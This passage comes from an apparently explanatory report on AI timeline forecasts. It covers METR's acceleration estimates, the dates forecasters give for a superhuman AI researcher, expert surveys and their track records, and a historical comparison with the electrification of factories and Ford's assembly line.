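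The public scores alone allow a different reading. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models had a similar jump in 2024, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled. OpenAI had just started training models to reason at length, and nobody credited the jump to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models had no such jump in 2024. On this reading, they had the same jump a year later, and each company has sped up once.

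If so, Anthropic might keep up its faster pace without accelerating further, and forecasts that assume continued acceleration would give dates that are too early. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this reading fairly well, since OpenAI's faster progress was already part of the earlier trend. METR suggests two other explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

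### A second sign, from OpenAI

OpenAI's data show an even sharper change, though in a narrower measure. Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) because he wants AI companies to use this measure in shared safety standards.

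Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In the units researchers normally use, a fall of 0.156 means that the model gives the correct next piece of text about 17% more probability on average, and a fall of 0.022 means about 2% more.

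In gw's Shortform (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw offers a more mundane explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once, and the line bends at almost exactly that point. A company catching up on two years of delayed progress will appear to be accelerating, but the gain is a one-time effect. gw doesn't insist that this happened, only that METR should have considered it as the default explanation.

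Even if loss really were falling faster, that wouldn't translate directly into ability. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, where OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, ability at a fixed level of loss still rises about 52% as fast as it does at the open frontier, where loss is also falling.

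The broader indexes of ability don't show the bend seen in the loss curve. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, from a lightly reviewed research note, that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text. For now, the loss data are suggestive but a poor basis for predicting a date.

### How the November forecasts reached 2027

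Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes a huge increase in researchers' productivity, so an acceleration of 1.7 may be more significant than it sounds. She works at METR and wasn't part of the Anthropic study.

DeepMind's growth rates illustrate the first step. In a normal year, more and better hardware multiplies effective compute by 3.75 and better algorithms multiply it by 3, for a total of 11.25. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' growth into one, a factor of about 127. If hardware still contributes only a factor of 3.75, algorithms have to contribute a factor of nearly 34, which is more than three years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate. Cotra's own assumptions give about 2.5 to 3 times the normal rate, and she carries forward a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

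Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that speeds up their thinking doesn't give them more of it. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same amount of experiment compute, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate for today from that range to about 10 times, meaning that everyone at Anthropic gets ten days' work done each calendar day. If capabilities keep rising and the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

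Lifland and colleagues updated their forecast five days after METR's study came out. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The forecasters now tried several methods for dating the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which would let a company do without human researchers:

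| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a small model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
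| Filter the full AI Futures model | February 2027 |

The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions, then filter out all runs except those in which AI is speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of the remaining runs reach SAR by February 2027. When the forecasters also require a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the SAR dates get later, because the runs that meet both conditions have slower growth.

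The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from one company, Anthropic, and several rely on what its staff say about their own productivity. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, they would skew nearly all the methods in the same direction. Some of the simple extrapolations also leave out any further speedup from automation, which would make their dates too late rather than too early.

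From this, the update's authors all concluded that SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. They wrote quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

Others who accept most of this evidence are a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. His forecast changed less than most people's because he already believed the companies' claims about their internal progress. He also reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

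### The case for later dates

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind about what follows from them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives several reasons, perhaps the most important of which concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. An AI company can test training ideas on its own computers, but improving a system at work outside AI research may require data that people have to collect slowly in the world. METR studied only AI research, so its findings shouldn't change the mind of anyone who already thought this later step would be slow. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm view.

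He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but not experiment compute, and a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to give them more compute. According to one model, if experiment compute grew at twice its usual pace, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast. AI would then account for less of the speedup. The part due to compute also couldn't continue indefinitely, because a company can't keep raising its spending on experiments at twice the usual rate forever.

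Anthropic employees have also used emoji in informal Slack polls to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October 2026 the reported uplift had reached 12x. Tadepalli calculates that a company with a true uplift of even 7x would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its AI. Making every researcher seven times as fast is worth far more than hiring seven times as many, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and wait for each other. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade.

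OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3x. But OpenAI asked them to compare the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an earlier model that was already useful, so 1.3x leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributes. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be a little higher.

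METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May, in its review of an Anthropic risk report. It thought the report's staff survey was weak evidence because of the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and the trouble people have judging their own speedup.

Uncertainty about present uplift affects the date as much as the doubling time does. This calculation uses Kokotajlo's threshold of 20x and his doubling time of five months, and treats both estimates of present uplift as if they described coding. If uplift is now 12x, the extra speed (the multiplier minus one) has to grow from 11 to 19, which takes about four months. If uplift is 1.3x, the extra speed has to grow from 0.3 to 19, which takes two and a half years. With December 2026 as the starting point, the automated coder would arrive in April 2027 or in mid-2029, depending on whose account of a working day is more accurate.

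Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up with its competitors' public models. If a company with better AI could use it to pull steadily ahead, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models are probably still weaker. He gives no date, and his argument is consistent with superintelligence arriving in either 2029 or 2060.

### Surveys of AI researchers

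Surveys collect opinions from people who mostly don't build forecasting models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the late-2023 survey that produced the date of 2047. The researchers invited people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, and others gave the chance of reaching it within a set number of years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

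The survey question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption. The averaged forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2027, although people cite the survey for a distant date.

For the automation of all occupations, the curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, which conflicts with the 50% date of 2047 for "every task". Different respondents answered the two questions, so few of them contradicted themselves. Before answering, those asked about occupations considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may bring to mind obstacles that the words "every task" don't. The gap is a good reason to treat both dates as rough, whatever its cause.

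The people who took the survey knew a lot about AI, but most had little practice at forecasting, and they answered before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which it regularly asks the same few hundred experts new questions. In the first results, the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, with AI outdoing any human software engineer and doing years of research in weeks or days. The average expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress, with AI being a useful assistant but not transforming anything.

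### Forecasting platforms and superforecasters

A forecasting platform lets anyone submit a probability for a defined event, then combines the answers, often giving more weight to recent forecasts. Since 2020, the best-known platform, Metaculus, has hosted a question on when the first general AI system will arrive. At the end of 2024 the median answer was about 2031. To qualify, a system has to pass a long conversational test against expert judges, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The last requirement makes the date hard to compare with the others, because a system could outperform every living scientist and still fail for lack of robotic hands good enough to build the car.

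Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics over a year or two. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, they estimated when Nick Bostrom would agree that AGI existed. Their median answers were about a 1% chance by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened, and dramatic technological breaks are rare. This protects them against hype but helps them little when a trend changes. These forecasts predate ChatGPT's release, so they are better evidence of how the method works than of what superforecasters believe now.

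### What company leaders expect

The leaders of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how good their unreleased models are. They also use their predictions to raise money. Some of their statements commit them to a prediction much more firmly than others.

Sam Altman wrote in a 2024 essay that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" but might take longer. Two thousand days from the essay's publication is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is more specific, but it is a target for the company's own work, and OpenAI gives no probability of meeting it. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

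Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the same year that AGI was probably five to ten years away. Estimates have differed by years even among the companies with the most inside knowledge, partly because powerful AI and AGI aren't the same thing.

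A recent statement from Anthropic may carry more weight because the company made it to investors in a filing for a share offering, where a misleading claim can be expensive. Cotra reports that Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which is double the fastest sustained pace of research from before AI contributed much to it. Cotra reads METR's study as showing that the company has already crossed this threshold. However, the threshold concerns the speed of research and doesn't establish when superintelligence will follow.

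### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No action to slow development |
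| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, by naive extrapolation | The acceleration compounds |
| Tadepalli, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 | None stated |
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Development as fast as is technically feasible |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company goal |
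| Expert panel, 2025 | Rapid AI progress | 23% by 2030 | None |
| Metaculus, end of 2024 | General AI, including some robotics | Median about 2031 | None |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | All occupations automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | No major disruption to science |
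| Superforecasters, 2022 | AGI, in Bostrom's judgement | About 1% by 2030, 20% by 2050, 75% by 2100 | None |

An average of these dates would be meaningless because they refer to different events. The midpoint between 2027 and 2116 is about 2071, which is a forecast of neither a superhuman AI researcher nor the end of human occupations. Mowshowitz lists several more events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Someone could expect that point to come decades after superintelligence, or shortly before anyone notices that superintelligence exists.

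The forecasts also assume different conditions. A forecast that assumes no slowdown can be correct even if superintelligence arrives ten years later than predicted, provided that governments or companies caused the delay. Averaging it with a forecast that already allows for new laws would mix an estimate that includes such delays with one that excludes them. The November forecasts also rely so heavily on METR's study that forecasts from five people who have read it are not independent.

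It makes sense to compare forecasters' probabilities when they are for the same event by the same date. The closest match in the table is SAR by the end of 2027, assuming nobody slows development. Lifland and colleagues put the probability above 50% and Mowshowitz puts it somewhat below 50%, a much smaller disagreement than the range of published dates suggests.

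## How accurate have such forecasts been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 or 2047, but researchers have scored older predictions of human-level AI and many recent forecasts of narrower outcomes, such as test results and company revenue. The best-known early predictions expected human-level AI much too soon, while most of the recent forecasts underestimated the pace of progress.

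### Predictions before 2012

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. By 1985 the leading commercial AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules that specialists had written by hand and could not handle problems those rules did not cover.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in predictions like Simon's. Their database held 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone had given a range. The dates were often fifty years apart, but 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. A date that far away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but any embarrassment over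 a wrong prediction will come late in their career. The paper also found little support for a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

People often cite Armstrong and Sotala (2012) for a different, mistaken finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the paper's spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, and several people, including I. J. Good, were on both sides of the comparison. They agreed that they had made a mistake. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation, and the groups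 did differ, although the data were sparse. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Nearly as many of the other researchers' predictions were for more than 75 years ahead.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, thinks optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. If so, a collection of published predictions makes the whole field look more overconfident than it was. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The database seems to count his entire survey as one prediction.

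Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and their dates had typically been about as far ahead as those in the rest. From this similarity, Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions shared the same faults. This is weak evidence, because only predictions with fairly near dates could have failed by then. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, could not yet have failed.

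Their more general argument has held up better. Experts judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but people who predict human-level AI get no such feedback. People are also fairly good at estimating how long a lot of hard work will take, but bad at estimating when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was then unsolved. Forecasts that extend the growth of computing power assume that enough hard work will produce superintelligence. If it needs an idea that nobody has had, the growth rate is little help in predicting the date.

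### Forecasts since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and it has since scored 38 of the questions. Four of those 38 were about AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached the gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

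Experts predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts did worse on clean energy. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both fields were more optimistic about their technology than superforecasters were, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

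In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored a newer set of forecasts, covering the 18 months to October 2026, from superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He was more bullish than most, but he also greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. He had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 94% by September 2026.

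Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favourable picture. It covers 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI, around the start of 2025. Their median forecasts for the end of that year were close to the actual results on several tests, but not on revenue.

| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
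| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (hacking) score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
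| AI Digest survey | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest survey | Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% |

The AI Digest group predicted FrontierMath results well, although it answered months before Todd did. But the survey recruited its respondents through posts on X and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Even this group, which was unusually inclined to expect fast progress, predicted only about half the actual revenue.

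Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it goes to 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and more than half the gain comes in the last six months. Someone who saw it rise only six points in the first year could easily conclude that the test would last for many years.

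The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026. At the time, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability was one that took a person 1.5 hours. The experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what METR's long-run trend of a doubling every seven months would give. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

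AI progress in research mathematics came decades earlier than forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

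Company leaders were the only group in Todd's comparison to err towards optimism, and he thinks they did so only slightly. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, a leader's "two years" would mean two to six years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher, marking four of five settled predictions as missed. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the website picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and it counts a prediction that was a few months early the same as one that was decades early.

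### How one team's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project publishes its revised forecasts along with its reasons for changing them. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP), Lifland explains that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing in 2024, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years. Many readers took the title as the team's median forecast.

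A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be earlier than their median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029, and 50% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

Over the rest of 2025, the forecast dates got later. Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 in April to 2035 in November. One reason was a METR experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. In December, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

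In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen more slowly than predicted, while OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster. They also disclosed an error in a published graph of task lengths. Progress had kept up with the curve they meant to draw but was at only 66% of the pace of the curve they published.

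In 2026 the dates moved earlier again:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress on coding tasks |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New evidence and ways of estimating the date |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

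Every row except the last gives a median date for an automated coder. The last row is for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which has to be able to do everything an automated coder does and more. The coder would therefore arrive no later than the SAR, so Lifland's expected date for the coder moved at least four years earlier in less than a year.

Some of this movement is to be expected from a good forecaster. Anyone who expects to move to an earlier date next month should move now, so the direction of a good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict. This team has revised its dates in both directions, and they stayed within the ranges it had published. A new expectation of 2027 is within the range Kokotajlo gave in August and within Lifland's much wider range.

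The speedup that METR's study implied in November was a bigger surprise, since Lifland and colleagues had given it less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. A single miss like that doesn't discredit a model, because even well-calibrated forecasters see 4% events about once in 25 tries. The speedup was also only an estimate. At the low end of METR's plausible range, it would be 1.24 times rather than the 1.7 that the team used, assuming AI still caused 80% of the increase.

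The case against the method is that some of the largest changes to the forecast had little to do with new events. When the team rebuilt its model in December 2025, the date moved by three to five years, so the old model must have been uncertain by at least that much in ways its users couldn't see. Part of the April change came from Kokotajlo's revised judgement about one input. After the November miss, the team listed possible explanations but could not settle on one. Without knowing why the model missed an acceleration, the team can't be confident in its predictions for the next stage. The team has been unusually open about all this, which is a reason to take its evidence seriously but doesn't make its dates accurate to within a year or two.

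### The limits of a track record

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, conclude that the field has too few settled forecasts to tell how reliable its forecasters are. Language models drafted most of the report's text under the direction of human researchers, who checked it. Todd's results illustrate the problem of having few settled forecasts. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given. If those were 80% ranges and the questions were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time.

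The questions are closely related. One advance, such as training models to reason at length, can raise scores in mathematics, programming and hacking at once, so several missed forecasts may come from a single mistake.

The errors also don't always go in the same direction. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), a 2021 analysis of 64 settled Metaculus questions on AI found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Adding a fixed correction to today's forecasts because the last few underestimated progress would assume that forecasters learn nothing from their mistakes. Todd says that he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were better afterwards.

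A more serious difficulty is that accuracy over a year or two has so far been very little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. People who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree about whether such tests measure progress towards superintelligence at all.

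Some people who make and score forecasts have a stake in them. Company leaders need investors, and groups that campaign on AI risk get more attention when the predicted dates are near. Todd was partly scoring his own work, though he marked himself down. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that outsiders test the influential models.

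### How much weight can a median carry?

A policymaker should treat a median date for superintelligence as uncertain by at least several years, even when it comes from careful people. One new study or rebuilt model has been enough to move such dates by years. Combining forecasts helps somewhat, if they are about the same event. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

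The spread around the median is more useful than the median itself, but it may be too narrow, because it usually reflects uncertainty within a model and leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. The recent record justifies taking the early end of the range seriously, since the forecasters who most doubted rapid progress did worst. The late end is still possible, because AI could keep beating forecasts on tests for years and still lack something that superintelligence requires.

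In August 2026, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that one would arrive by June 2027. Three months later he thought an even more capable system would probably arrive in 2027. If the later forecast is right, a government that had planned around his August median would have lost two years or more of preparation, while one that had planned for his 10% date would have lost little or none.

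## How long did electricity and mass production take to change the economy, and when did policy respond?

Thomas Edison opened the first commercial central power station in the United States in 1882, but factories did not get a large gain in productivity from electricity until the 1920s. The main New Deal laws on labour, pensions and electricity date from 1935 to 1938, more than fifty years after Edison's station opened. Some of the Progressive Era reforms that OpenAI also cites came much sooner, before electricity had changed the economy much.

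### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Edison's Pearl Street station in New York had 59 customers after a month, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, and they used its power for lamps. A manufacturer probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883.

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineers' accounts from the period to reconstruct what happened next. In a typical factory of 1880, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried power from this line shaft to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft, so manufacturers could not simply arrange them in the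 order of the work.

At first, factory owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now get power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor was unchanged.

In the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each electric motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. A manager could stop one workshop while the others ran, or put a workshop in a separate wing. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but energy was at most about 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving lowered that cost by less than 1%.

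The large gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without shafts and belts overhead, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work and use cranes to move heavy parts anywhere in the building. They could also let in daylight and add rooms without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so he had a commercial interest in electric drive. But a customer, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have chosen electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

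Engineers understood the benefits of electrification about twenty years before most factories had them. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. It didn't pay manufacturers to scrap factories that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to work out the details for each kind of factory, and few had experience with the new approach.

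Devine also describes practical obstacles. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and were still doing so in 1928. Electricity also had to become easier to buy. In 1909, 64% of factories' motor capacity ran on power they generated themselves, but by 1919, 57% ran on power from utilities. A few owners never rebuilt, and one shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

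### The numbers by decade

*An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) gives the horsepower of the engines and motors that drove factory machinery, along with an index of output per hour worked. The figures for homes come from several sources. The 1920 figure is from a study guide, Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, and is best treated as approximate.

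| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Homes with electricity | Manufacturing output per hour (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | No figure | 127 |
| 1899 | 5% | 3% (1900) | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 8% (1907) | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 35% (1920) | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 68% | 322 |
| 1939 | 86% | 79% (1940) | 376 (1937) |

Electricity took 37 years after the Pearl Street power station opened to reach half of factory power. It took 17 years to reach 5%, and later rose from a quarter to more than half in a single decade. Anyone who waited until electricity was important before thinking about it would have had much less than 37 years to respond.

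Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by 52% in the 1920s. We would expect this if manufacturers had bought electric motors for years before reorganising their factories.

The improvement had other causes besides electricity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, so they looked for causes that affected nearly all of them. One was the electric factory. Another was the end of mass immigration from Europe. Before 1914, an average of more than a million immigrants had arrived each year, but war interrupted immigration and Congress then restricted it. Relative to prices, the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher after 1920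 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which suited factories where one careless worker could hold up everybody else.

Policy also helped electricity spread. David and Wright point out that the price of power from state-regulated utilities fell substantially in real terms after 1914, partly because political changes had largely freed the utilities from regulation by individual towns. The utilities could then build large power stations and serve whole regions. So policy was part of how electricity changed the economy, as well as a later response to that change.

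David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, concludes that such changes typically take decades. A new general-purpose technology requires new buildings, skills, regulations and kinds of organisation, and the economy may do worse while people work these out.

### Ford's assembly line

Mass production spread much faster within one company, Ford. In 1913 engineers at its Highland Park plant in Michigan tried assembling magnetos, an electrical part of the Model T, on a moving line. Assembly Magazine reports that, after some adjustments, the time per magneto fell from 20 minutes to five. The engineers then tried the idea on the chassis. IndustryWeek's *Ford Launched the Modern Assembly Line a Century Ago and Changed Society* reports that the time to assemble a car fell from 12.5 hours to 93 minutes, an eightfold improvement. Over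 the following years the price of a Model T fell from $850 to less than $300, according to Ford.

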